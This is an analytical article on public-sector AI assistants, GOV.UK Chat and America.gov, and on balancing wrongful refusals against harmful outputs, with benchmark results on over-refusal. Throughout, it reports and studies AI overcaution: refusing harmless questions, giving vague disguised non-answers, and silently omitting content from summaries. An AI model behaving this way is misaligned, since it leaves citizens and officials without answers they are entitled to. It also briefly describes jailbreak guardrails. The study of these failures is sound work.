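# Weighing wrongful refusals against harmful outputs in public-sector AI assistants

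## Government assistants and how they handle a question

A public-sector assistant is a system that a public body offers to citizens or its own staff, built on a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to write new text). Citizens ask these assistants about benefits, tax, visas and driving licences, and officials use them for documents and casework. The public body, called the deployer, usually takes a model trained by a company and decides which subjects the assistant will cover and how cautious it will be.

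A government assistant can fail people in two ways. It can produce a harmful output, which is an answer that leaves the user or a third party worse off than a refusal would have, such as a wrong deadline that causes a family to lose a payment. It can also commit a wrongful refusal by withholding the substance of an answer that it could and should have given. Making the assistant more cautious usually reduces harmful outputs but increases wrongful refusals, so the deployer has to decide how much of each to accept.

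### Assistants in service in late 2026

The main British example is GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds and runs it, as well as GOV.UK, the UK government's website for official guidance. People open the assistant in the GOV.UK phone app, type a question in ordinary language and get a short answer with links to the pages it came from. The official user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), labels the tool experimental and tells people to double-check its answers, because AI systems sometimes produce false information that sounds confident.

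The White House launched a newer American counterpart, America.gov, on September 29, 2026. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that the site draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility. It only gives information for now, but the administration promises that people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there by early 2027. *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reported that an executive order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site.

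America.gov declines some questions, although a White House press release said Americans could ask it "any question". Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, tried one of the site's suggested questions, about how to invest in a child's future. The reply opened with a disclaimer that the assistant could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then listed some methods that families typically use.

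Assistants for officials get less publicity than those for the public. Recent British projects include systems that analyse responses to public consultations and tools that help civil servants with routine tasks and documents, according to Government Transformation's *AI-powered GOV.UK Chat to streamline access to public services*. When one of these assistants refuses a request, the official can normally do the job by hand, and a citizen waiting on the result may never learn of the refusal.

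### One question through GOV.UK Chat

GDS has published enough about how GOV.UK Chat works for readers to follow a single question from start to finish. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives those passages to the language model with an instruction to answer only from them. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) uses the example of a new parent who asks, "I have just had a baby, how can the government help me?"

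Before a question reaches any model, a simple pattern-matcher scans it for personal data. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sets out the rules in *GOV.UK Chat*, its official record of the pilot version, published in October 2025. Text with an @ in the middle and no spaces counts as an email address, and sixteen digits in a row count as a card number. A single match makes the system reject the whole question and tell the user so. A parent who adds a phone number in the hope of a call back gets no answer, even if the rest of the message is ordinary.

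A language model then sorts the question by intent. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls this part the question router. The model picks from a fixed set of response strategies. It answers a greeting with a greeting, sends a genuine question on to the search, and points a request for advice elsewhere, because the assistant does not give advice. The new parent's question should pass, but "Should I go back to work or stay at home and claim?" probably would not. The line between explaining guidance and giving advice is not sharp, and a router that treats too many questions as requests for advice will turn away people whose answer is on GOV.UK. If the question is only vague, the system can ask the user to clarify instead of refusing, though this delays the answer.

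The question then goes through a guardrail, a filter on the text that enters or leaves the model. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes the input guardrail as a separate call to a language model that only decides whether the user is attempting a jailbreak, a trick to make the system produce something it should not. This model returns a pass or a fail, and a question that fails goes no further. A question about a new baby is unlikely to fail, but any such filter will sometimes misjudge an oddly worded message.

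The search runs over about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. GDS selected those pages from more than 700,000 by excluding whole types of document, mainly those likely to contain personal data. The system converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for passages with similar numbers, so a question containing "had a baby" can find guidance on maternity pay. It then re-ranks the results to bring current, authoritative pages to the top. The model has little or nothing to work from if the guidance on the topic is thin, the search misses the right page, or GDS left that page out. The answer can then fail in a way the user cannot see.

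The model uses the retrieved passages to write an answer and cites the pages. If the passages cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer and points to the nearest guidance. If they do not cover the question, the user may get no answer, because GDS holds that a partial response or none is better than misleading information.

An assistant that cannot answer a question can still help the user. GDS's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* includes the example of a user who wants the latest accounts of a Scout group's charity, which the assistant cannot open. The assistant can reply that it cannot answer directly, but if its instructions tell it to work out what the user is trying to do, it can help them find the accounts instead.

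Before the parent sees the answer, another call to a language model checks the draft against a list of rules covering such things as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. DSIT adds tone, quality and the giving of advice to that list. The user sees the answer only if it passes. A false alarm at this stage is especially wasteful because the system has already found the guidance and written a reply, possibly a correct one, which it then discards. The check returns the numbers of the rules that the draft broke, so GDS can in principle count how many answers each rule blocks.

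### The pilots and the public release

GDS tested the assistant with the public twice before releasing it, and published the results in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (March 2026). In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions using a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks using a version inside the app.

The accuracy score rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard GOV.UK applies to its published content. The remaining 10% is not a rate of harm, because many of those answers were incomplete, addressing only some parts of the question.

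The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its remit, a measure called the in-scope answer rate. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions, which seems the natural reading, then out of 100 in-scope questions about 79 got an accurate answer, 9 got a flawed one and 12 got none. On that reading, failing to answer was more common than giving a flawed answer, although the figures do not show how many of the 12 the assistant could safely have answered. GDS also gives no answer rate to accompany the earlier accuracy figure of 76%, so part of the gain in accuracy could have come from leaving hard questions unanswered.

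Users made 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots, roughly one for every 52 questions, and the guardrails stopped all of them. GDS did not publish how many innocent questions the same checks blocked. DSIT reports that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and a separate IT health check found the system resilient overall, with the caution in both cases that some future attempt might succeed.

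In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users called the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied with it, though the survey appears to have had only 45 responses.

GDS then opened the tool to all users of the app on March 26, 2026, without advertising it, and launched it officially on May 14. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by the official launch, more than 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, and that it was performing as well as in the recent pilot. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), so only a small fraction had tried the assistant. In August 2026 GDS was still calling the assistant experimental. GDS had planned to start testing ways to bring it to the GOV.UK website later in the year.

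### Why caution and help pull against each other

In July 2024, the GOV.UK Chat team decided to add a check on finished answers. Testers who were trying to make the system misbehave had exposed problems that the team did not think it could fix by rewording the model's instructions. In its decision note, *Output guardrails* (2024), the team recognised that false alarms would limit what the service could do for people and that misses would let inappropriate messages through. It was willing to accept misses because the pilot was closed. It might well have decided differently if the service had been open to the whole public.

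Reducing one error tends to increase the other because many good answers are hard for a filter to tell from bad ones. An explanation of how to appeal against a benefit decision, for example, shares most of its vocabulary with legal advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant drafts 900 sound answers and 100 harmful ones, and that a guardrail gives each draft a risk score. At a lenient setting it blocks 60 harmful drafts and 20 sound ones. At a strict setting it blocks 90 harmful drafts and 150 sound ones. The stricter setting therefore blocks 30 more harmful answers and 130 more sound ones, or more than four sound answers for each harmful one. A guardrail like the one in GOV.UK Chat returns a verdict rather than a score, but the wording of its rules similarly affects how strict it is. The rule "do not give legal advice" would allow many answers that "do not discuss legal matters"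 would block.

When a draft answer is borderline, chance may decide whether an assistant gives it or refuses. This seems to have happened on America.gov in its first two days. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, recounts that on launch day the site answered that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. The next morning it declined the same question as "political commentary", while a colleague in Arkansas still got the answer, and by the time the article came out Lotz was getting it again. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, suggested that such questions may be borderline cases of what the model treats as too political, so that chance decides. The site also runs on two different models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and may reuse stored answers for up to two hours, and either could produce the same pattern. Rumman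 Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, also thought chance possible but added that the guardrails could be shaping answers to suit the president or the president's party. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the site's settings.

The trade-off between the two errors holds for a given system, but a better system can reduce both. In the invented example, a more accurate guardrail might block 80 harmful drafts and only 10 sound ones, which is more harmful drafts and fewer sound ones than the lenient setting blocks. Better retrieval helps earlier in the process, because a model given the right page can answer correctly where it would otherwise have guessed wrong or declined. GDS credits its rise in accuracy to its data scientists' work and to advances in the underlying models. It added clarifying questions because some people in the web pilot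 had received no answer after phrasing things in a way the assistant could not answer with confidence.

Improvements of this kind also have drawbacks, and in GOV.UK Chat the drawback is mostly delay. The newest models were more capable but slower, and an answer took 10.7 seconds on average. Satisfaction rose when GDS simulated quicker replies. One remedy is to show the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest, and the government's roadmap page for the *GOV.UK app* schedules this for March 2027. A guardrail that checks the finished answer would then act only after users had seen part of it, which is presumably why GDS expects to redesign some of its guardrails first.

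### What is different for a government

A government has to serve anyone who comes to it, whereas a company can limit a product to adults, paying customers or people comfortable with software. In GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), the team says it is building "for everyone", although users so far need a suitable smartphone. People also bring their own cases to any official channel. Some pilot users wanted an adviser with access to their personal information, which the assistant cannot offer. In the comments under GDS's launch announcement, a citizenship applicant asked whose photograph to attach to the referees' forms, and another person wanted help with an e-visa that would not link to an account.

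Many of these people have no other provider, since only the UK government grants British citizenship or pays the State Pension. A person whom GOV.UK Chat refuses can still search the website or telephone the department, and GDS is working on ways to pass users to departmental support, so a refusal matters less for now. It will matter more if these other routes shrink, and DSIT counts "reducing reliance on traditional channels" among the tool's benefits. Once America.gov handles applications as well as questions, a refusal there could delay a claim as well as an answer.

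Both errors matter more when an assistant's answers carry official authority. Lotz points out that statements carrying the government's authority now depend on models, instructions and guardrails that the public cannot see. GDS tries to keep users from trusting its assistant too much by showing a warning at the start and source links under every answer. Even so, users told GDS that the assistant felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot, and people who take an answer as official have less reason to check it. A refusal can mislead for the same reason. A parent who asks whether any help exists and gets no answer may conclude that there is none.

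## What counts as a wrongful refusal

Whether the assistant wrongly refused that parent depends on why it didn't answer. If GOV.UK has a page on help for new parents but the search missed it, the parent should have had an answer. If the parent asked which local nursery has the kindest staff, no official page could have answered that, and the assistant was right to refuse.

A refusal is any response that withholds a substantive answer to the user's question. It is wrongful when the request was legitimate, an adequate answer was available to the system, and no sound rule put the request out of scope.

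AI researchers usually use a narrower definition. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines over-refusal as the tendency of a safety-trained model to reject harmless prompts because it mistakes them for toxic ones. One of its examples is "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a program. This definition covers only mistakes about danger. A government assistant also leaves questions unanswered because its search failed or its instructions were too strict, and a claimant who gets no answer for those reasons loses just as much.

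### The three conditions

A request is legitimate if a conscientious official who knew only what the assistant knows would have no good reason to see it as an attempt at fraud or harm. If refusing illegitimate requests counted as wrongful, a deployer could improve its record by helping people forge payslips. Neither alarming words nor the legal status of the person asking makes a request illegitimate.

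An adequate answer is correct and complete enough for the person to act on. It is available if it is in the documents the system can search or in material the user has supplied. If the definition ignored availability, every honest "I don't know" would count as an error, and deployers would have a reason to let their assistants guess. The test applies to the whole system, so a refusal is wrongful if the search misses a page that contains the answer, even if declining was reasonable given the passages the language model received.

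A wrongful refusal is an error, but it isn't necessarily anyone's fault. An assistant with weak evidence for an answer may be right to withhold it, even if a later check shows that the answer was correct. A deployer that tolerated no wrongful refusals would have to let the assistant answer nearly everything.

A scope rule is sound if it serves a purpose that the deployer could defend to the person refused, and if it fits the request. Without this condition, a driving-licence assistant would be at fault for declining to write a wedding speech. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) lists four reasons a rule may not deserve to be followed. The body that made it may have lacked the authority, its content may be indefensible, someone may be applying it unfairly, or the case may deserve an exception. The list is meant for rules that people want to break, such as those of landlords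 and employers, but it also applies to a deployer's own rules. For example, GOV.UK Chat's blanket rejection of messages with personal data has a sound purpose but seems too broad, because the system could presumably delete a phone number and answer the rest.

A deployer probably cannot rely on the model to make exceptions that its rules leave out. Pattison and colleagues tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule, most of them involving a rule that was plainly unjust, absurd or misapplied. The models declined to help in 75.4% of the cases with a bad rule, and in more than half of those refusals they had discussed what was wrong with the rule. Grok 4 helped with the highest share of requests to evade bad rules, 58%, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade good ones, so greater willingness to help did not mean better judgement. Most questions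 to a benefits assistant are unlike these requests, so the percentages do not apply there.

### Kinds of non-answer

Suppose a carer asks, "Can I take a weekend job and keep my Carer's Allowance?" Carer's Allowance is a British benefit with a limit on earnings. The table gives invented examples of seven kinds of reply.

| Kind of reply | What the carer reads | Count it as a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
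| Safety refusal | "I can't help with claiming benefits while working." | Yes |
| Abstention | "I'm not sure of the current rule, so I can't answer." | Yes |
| Scope limit | "I only answer questions about driving." | Yes, on a separate line |
| Referral | "Please telephone the benefit office." | Yes, if it replaces an answer the system had |
| Clarifying question | "How much would you earn each week?" | Only if no answer follows |
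| Partial answer | "There is an earnings limit. I can't tell you which expenses you can deduct." | No, if it gives the main point and admits the gap |
| Disguised non-answer | "Many carers work. It is important to consider how a job may affect you." | Yes |

Whether a refusal is wrongful depends on the three conditions, but counting a reply as a refusal ensures that somebody checks. The reason for the refusal matters mainly to the deployer, because it indicates what to fix. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a 2024 classification of refusals, separates cases where a model is unable to answer from cases where it is not allowed to. An abstention calls for better documents or a better search, while a safety refusal of a harmless question calls for a change to a guardrail or to the model.

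Whether a reply counts as a refusal should depend on its content, not its opening words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses this way because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or announce an answer and then refuse. By this test, America.gov's reply about investing in a child's future was not a refusal, despite its opening disclaimer.

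Referrals are harder to classify. In its instructions for judging replies on sensitive topics, *Refusal Steering* (2025) counts a reply as a refusal if it appeals to official channels instead of answering. That is too strict for a government service, where the official channel is sometimes the answer. Someone who asks where to report a lost passport needs the name of the office. But the carer needs to know the earnings rule, and a telephone number only delays that answer.

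Whether a clarifying question counts as a wrongful refusal depends on what follows, so the deployer should judge the whole exchange. If the carer states her likely earnings and gets the rule, the question was a step towards an answer. If she leaves after being asked, the deployer cannot tell from the log whether she gave up or found the page herself, and should record the exchange as unresolved. GOV.UK Chat can ask such questions, but GDS has not published how often people go on to get an answer.

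Disguised non-answers are the easiest to miss. *Refusal Steering* instructs judges to watch for "superficial compliance" and to ask whether a reasonable person would feel adequately answered. That test is too lenient for a public service, because the carer may feel answered and still not know that a limit exists. A better test is whether the reply contains the fact she needs for her decision. Kim and Kim (2026) make a similar distinction in *Refuse without Refusal*, scoring partial refusals and overcautious replies as "pseudo-compliance" rather than help.

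### Five hard cases

A person who has left a violent partner asks how to keep a new address hidden. The mention of violence or secrecy may trigger a guardrail, and someone dodging a creditor could ask the same thing. But safety is the more likely purpose, and general information on keeping an address private gives a debtor little help, so the request is legitimate. Trusted organisations publish good guidance on related questions. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) checked models' answers about abuse through phones and online accounts against material from 22 of them, including the National Domestic Violence Hotline. Whether a government assistant can draw on such material depends on its document store. Replying with only a helpline number is right if the store has nothing on the question, but it is a wrongful refusal if the store covers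 it, in which case the answer should include both the guidance and the number.

Suppose an undocumented migrant asks an assistant whether a hospital will treat an emergency. The person may be in the country unlawfully, but asking what care is available breaks no law and doesn't help anyone else break one. If the health service publishes its rules on emergency treatment, an assistant that covers health should explain them. The difficulty is giving an adequate answer, because the person may also need to know about charges and whether the hospital passes details to the immigration authorities. If the guidance doesn't cover that last point, the assistant should explain the treatment rules and say plainly what it cannot answer.

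A benefit claimant asks how to contest a sanction, which is a cut in payments for breaking a condition of the benefit. The request is legitimate because the law provides a procedure for it. Pattison and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases from their experiment by instructing the model that wrote their requests to ask for ways round a rule, not for help with a complaint. An assistant might wrongly refuse this request if its ban on legal advice is too broad. Explaining where to send the challenge, by what date and with what evidence is ordinary guidance, while predicting whether the claimant will win is legal advice. The department that imposed the sanction has an interest in fewer challenges and may also run the assistant, so any rule against helping with challenges needs a better justification than usual.

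A 63-year-old might ask an assistant whether to accept redundancy or keep working until pension age. Official guidance does not cover which is better for this person, and a rule against personal recommendations is sound because the answer depends on health, savings and preferences that the assistant has no information about. Refusing to recommend either option is therefore rightful. But the guidance may cover how redundancy pay is taxed and how stopping work affects a pension, and withholding that information would be wrongful. Because one reply can contain both a rightful and a wrongful refusal, an evaluator has to split the question into parts and judge the reply to each.

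When a social worker gives an assistant a case file and asks it to summarize the abuse allegations, the request is part of the job and the file contains the answer. A general ban on describing abuse would make the tool useless for this work. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reproduces child-welfare records in which one objective is that a child will not be exposed to violence at home, so the subject comes up in routine paperwork. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two old, small Llama models to pick out themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. They found that the models' guardrails erased a substantial part of the men's accounts, though current models may do much better.

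The social worker would at least notice an open refusal. A summary that silently drops an allegation is worse, because the next reader will assume the file is complete. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies this risk in policing, where a guardrail might remove offensive words from a witness statement even though the exact words may be needed to prove the offence. The paper does not measure how often this happens. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on police use of language models, where participants pointed out that a 5% error rate might cover only missing "ums" or might include a missing confession. A deployer should count a silent omission as a refusal of the omitted part, and it may also be a harmful output.

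Social work tools may not get that kind of scrutiny. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes AI transcription spreading rapidly through front-line services. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body where Parker works, calls current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

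### Whether narrowing the scope makes a refusal rightful

A deployer writes its own scope rules, so it could try to make wrongful refusals count as rightful by excluding more subjects. *Cannot or Should Not?* classifies refusals as "Chain of Command" when they occur because the developer's instructions forbid an answer. A refusal can fit this category even if the instruction was a bad one.

A narrow scope can be justified. Staff can test an assistant on driving licences far more thoroughly than one that covers the whole of government, and they can maintain its source pages properly. Users can also understand its limits more easily. If it tells them it only covers driving, they know at once to look elsewhere, whereas a broad assistant with thin source material may give them a vague or wrong answer. Some limits follow the division of responsibility between departments, since a tax authority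 should not interpret immigration rules that another department sets.

The case against excluding out-of-scope refusals is that a deployer can improve its statistics by reclassifying questions, which doesn't help the people who ask them. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions, of which 800 are in scope, and answers 640 of those, or 80%. The deployer then removes a difficult subject that accounts for 150 in-scope questions, 50 of which the assistant used to answer. The assistant now answers 590 of 650 in-scope questions, or 91%, but 50 fewer people get an answer. Deployers are most tempted to remove subjects where a mistake would embarrass the department, such as sanctions and appeals, and people with those problems may have nowhere else to take them.

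A deployer can make a refusal rightful by narrowing the assistant's scope, but only if it has a reason it could give to the person it turns away, and that person has a realistic way to get the answer elsewhere. For example, it could exclude questions about a benefit if the assistant's answers on that benefit were wrong one time in four and the helpline was open. Excluding questions about appeals because they were lowering the assistant's score would not be justified. The reason for excluding the benefit questions would no longer hold if the helpline closed or the answers improved, so a deployer has to revisit its scope rules. It should also keep counting out-of-scope questions by subject, because otherwise nobody will see what the public wanted and did not get.

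### Safe completions

Many hard cases have an answer between full help and a flat refusal. OpenAI built this approach into the training of its GPT-5 model in 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness in older training, which taught a model to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on whether it judged the request acceptable. They gave OpenAI's earlier o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the blunter one, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

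Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that keeps to general guidance, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. A further stage of training scores each reply for helpfulness, *h*, and for compliance with the safety policy, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

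In a hypothetical example, a fully detailed but dangerous reply with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0 gets an overall score of 0. A curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1, and a useful general explanation with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6. This scoring therefore rewards the model for giving as much help as the policy allows.

Yuan and colleagues compared a refusal-trained model with a safe-completion model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers saw pairs of replies to 2,000 real user prompts on illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

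The gain for wrongful refusals, however, is smaller than those figures suggest. An automated grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, and scores rose by more than one point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign ones, which a model should answer. A flat refusal scores 1 and a reply with only general safety information scores 2, so part of the improvement comes from better refusals. *s* also measures only compliance with a content policy. A confident reply with the wrong benefit deadline wouldn't break that policy, so a government deployer would need a separate accuracy check.

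SafeSteer, another method from 2025, adjusts a model's internal activity as it generates text, pushing it towards safe content instead of a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal and is meant to add an explanation and constructive alternatives. That could soften a rightful refusal, but the carer would still not have the earnings rule.

### What users make of partial answers and wording

People seem to prefer partial help to a flat no. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 Americans a total of 3,840 chatbot replies and asked them to imagine a harmless or malicious motive for each question. The replies were bare refusals, refusals with reasons, redirections to a safer topic, partial compliance or full compliance. Participants liked full compliance best and partial compliance second. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction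 less than half as much as a bare refusal did.

Zheng and colleagues defined "partial compliance" as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, without disclosing that anything has been withheld. They say it creates "an illusion of compliance". Users minded this kind of reply least, but in a public service it is a disguised non-answer, and the deployer should count it as a refusal. The participants were playing a part and had no money or deadline at stake, which probably made vagueness easier to forgive. A satisfaction survey could be misleading for the same reason, if people fill it in before they find out what the reply left out. The study did not test clarifying questions, or partial answers with their gaps openly stated. The closest it came to such partial answers was redirection, which did better than a bare refusal but worse than the vague reply.

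The wording of open refusals has changed in the past two years. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4% or fewer. In 70% of all refusals the model gave a moral or legal objection to the request, in 23% it gave no reason, and in 7% it cited the system's own rules or abilities. The model offered other help in 55% of refusals and supplied some in 39%, a difference that matters when counting referrals.

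All those prompts were harmful, so an objection was often fair. But even on suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, about 40% of the refusals presented the request as wrong. This would do more damage in a wrongful refusal, where a claimant with a lawful question about a sanction would get no answer and the suggestion that they had done something wrong. Li and colleagues did not test how users reacted. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of AI refusals in creative writing, notes that reactions vary with tone and content, but that few researchers have looked at explanations fitted to a particular field. For a public service, the sensible default is to give the real reason for the refusal, such as a missing page or a scope rule, and to say who can answer.

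Stock refusal phrases may also make wrongful refusals more common. Kim and Kim trained small models on examples of refusals, some with a standard sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and some with only the reasons. They then asked the models harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one set of these questions, a Llama model answered 39% when trained with the stock sentence at the start and 71% when trained on reasons alone. Without the stock sentence, its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Kim and Kim argue that models trained with the stock sentence learn to react to surface features of a question, such as the words "blow up", instead of its meaning.

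## How often legitimate questions are refused

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that sound dangerous and counting how many it refuses. If it refuses 30 out of 200, its over-refusal rate is 15%. A fixed set of these requests, known as a benchmark, allows a fair comparison between models, but the rate depends heavily on which requests are in the set and what the researchers count as a refusal.

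### How the benchmarks work

XSTest, published in 2024, contains 250 safe prompts written by hand, including one that asks how to kill a Python process. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, declined to explain how to "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process". The later OR-Bench contains 80,000 prompts, produced by automated rewriting, that look toxic but are harmless, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026). Both benchmarks now serve mainly as a starting point. The newest models refuse almost nothing in XSTest, and recent studies tend to use selected parts of OR-Bench.

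Nobody can read millions of replies, so a second language model, called the judge, labels each one. OR-Bench's judge labels replies as direct answers, direct refusals or indirect refusals, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both kinds of refusal towards the refusal rate. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a scale from 1, for a direct answer, to 5, for a reply that rejects even safe related requests or scolds the user. A reply that hedges and leaves out key details scores 2, but a judge limited to "yes" or "no" could label it as either a refusal or an answer.

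Judges agree well on clear cases. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different companies, and their over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99 across models. Agreement can be much worse in real conversations. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used one judge to label replies in public chat logs and another to check the labels. The two agreed on 89% of first replies, but in ordinary traffic to GPT-4o mini, the second judge labelled as answers 82% of the replies the first had labelled as refusals. Kireyev thinks this model may often refuse softly. Matching stock phrases doesn't solve the problem either. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found that GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, while Claude Opus 5 tends to refuse in conversational language that a phrase-matcher misses.

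The judge normally decides only whether the model refused, and assumes that the request was harmless. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) states this assumption in its instructions to the judge. If the people or software that built the benchmark mislabelled a dangerous prompt as benign, a sensible refusal will count as an error.

A more serious limitation for governments is that these benchmarks only test for refusals that come from misjudging danger. They leave out refusals caused by failed searches or overly broad scope rules. Pattison and colleagues point out that the benchmarks also leave out refusals to help people get around rules that don't deserve to be obeyed.

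### Results from 2026

In the largest recent audit, Al Hasan and Biswas collected more than seven million replies from 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On OR-Bench, nine models refused fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1%, and Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7%. But Airavata refused only 1.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Teuken, a European model, refused more on XSTest (11.1%) than on OR-Bench (4.6%). A deployer that picked a model using only one of these benchmarks could easily choose badly.

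Across the models in the audit, the rate of compliance with harmful requests had almost no correlation with over-refusal (r = −0.03). Airavata refused more of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench than any other model, yet complied with 11.7% of the toxic ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the toxic ones. The trade-off may still hold within each system, but some models seem much better than others at telling the two kinds of request apart. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is proprietary, so the pattern is more useful than the individual rates.

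Jordan tested newer commercial models in August 2026. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused in each of three benchmarks. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench, and FalseReject is a newer collection.

| System | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5: provider's filter | 1.2 | 17.4 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 5: model itself | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
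| Claude Haiku 4.5: model itself | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol: model itself | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini: model itself | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: model itself | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: model itself | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

Someone who looked only at XSTest would conclude that over-refusal was nearly solved. FalseReject gives the opposite impression.

The two rows for Opus 5 show why a single refusal rate can mislead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a separate filter that can stop a request before or during the reply. On OR-Bench-Hard, this filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Readers who saw only the combined rate of 23.6% could attribute all of it to the model, although the filter accounted for almost three quarters. No other model in the test had a substantial rate of filter blocks.

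A deployer needs to distinguish the model's own refusals from blocks by the provider's filter because they have different remedies. The deployer may be able to reduce the model's refusals by rewriting its instructions or giving it more context. Nothing in the conversation can undo a filter block, so the deployer would have to raise the problem with the provider or use another model. Jordan distinguished them by reading the status codes that the providers' systems return with each reply. A tester who looked only at the chat window might not be able to tell them apart.

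Provider refusals can also be common in technical work. The benchmark *GlobeBench* (October 2026) tested 20 models on simulating the environments in which AI agents operate. It recorded 3,696 provider refusals, all from four Claude models, including the newer Opus 5.5. If every model received the same number of items, those four refused more than half of theirs. Refusal rates varied by type of item.

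The ranking of models by refusal rate can change with the subject. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave models biological sequences to screen for danger, which is itself a safety task. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of 100 harmless items, Claude Opus 4.8 with 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none, although Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of model refusals in Jordan's results on OR-Bench-Hard.

### Questions that citizens ask

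All these tests use prompts that sound risky. Most questions people ask a government do not sound risky, and researchers who tested models on ordinary ones found very few refusals.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions and answers based on 2,781 pages from GOV.UK. A language model wrote questions that the pages could answer, in the voices of people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. To make the questions sound natural, the researchers modelled the style on posts in public forums such as Reddit. The set covers all 16 subject areas on the GOV.UK home page, including benefits and childcare.

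Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models, which declined between 0% and about 1.6% of the questions. They call this "abstention", but their measure includes refusals for any reason, as well as replies that challenge the premise or give opposing views without answering. They did not count a disclaimer followed by an answer.

The real rate may be even closer to zero for most models. A small language model labelled the replies, and a human check showed that it wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150, or 0.67%. When the models saw no example answers first, only Kimi K2, at 1.37%, was clearly above that error rate. However, the labeller counted a reply as an abstention only if it was at least 92.5% confident, so it could have missed some vague non-answers. No model answered the full set of questions. Most answered 7,355, and the four ChatGPT models answered 500 each, so a 0.2% rate for a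 ChatGPT model is one question.

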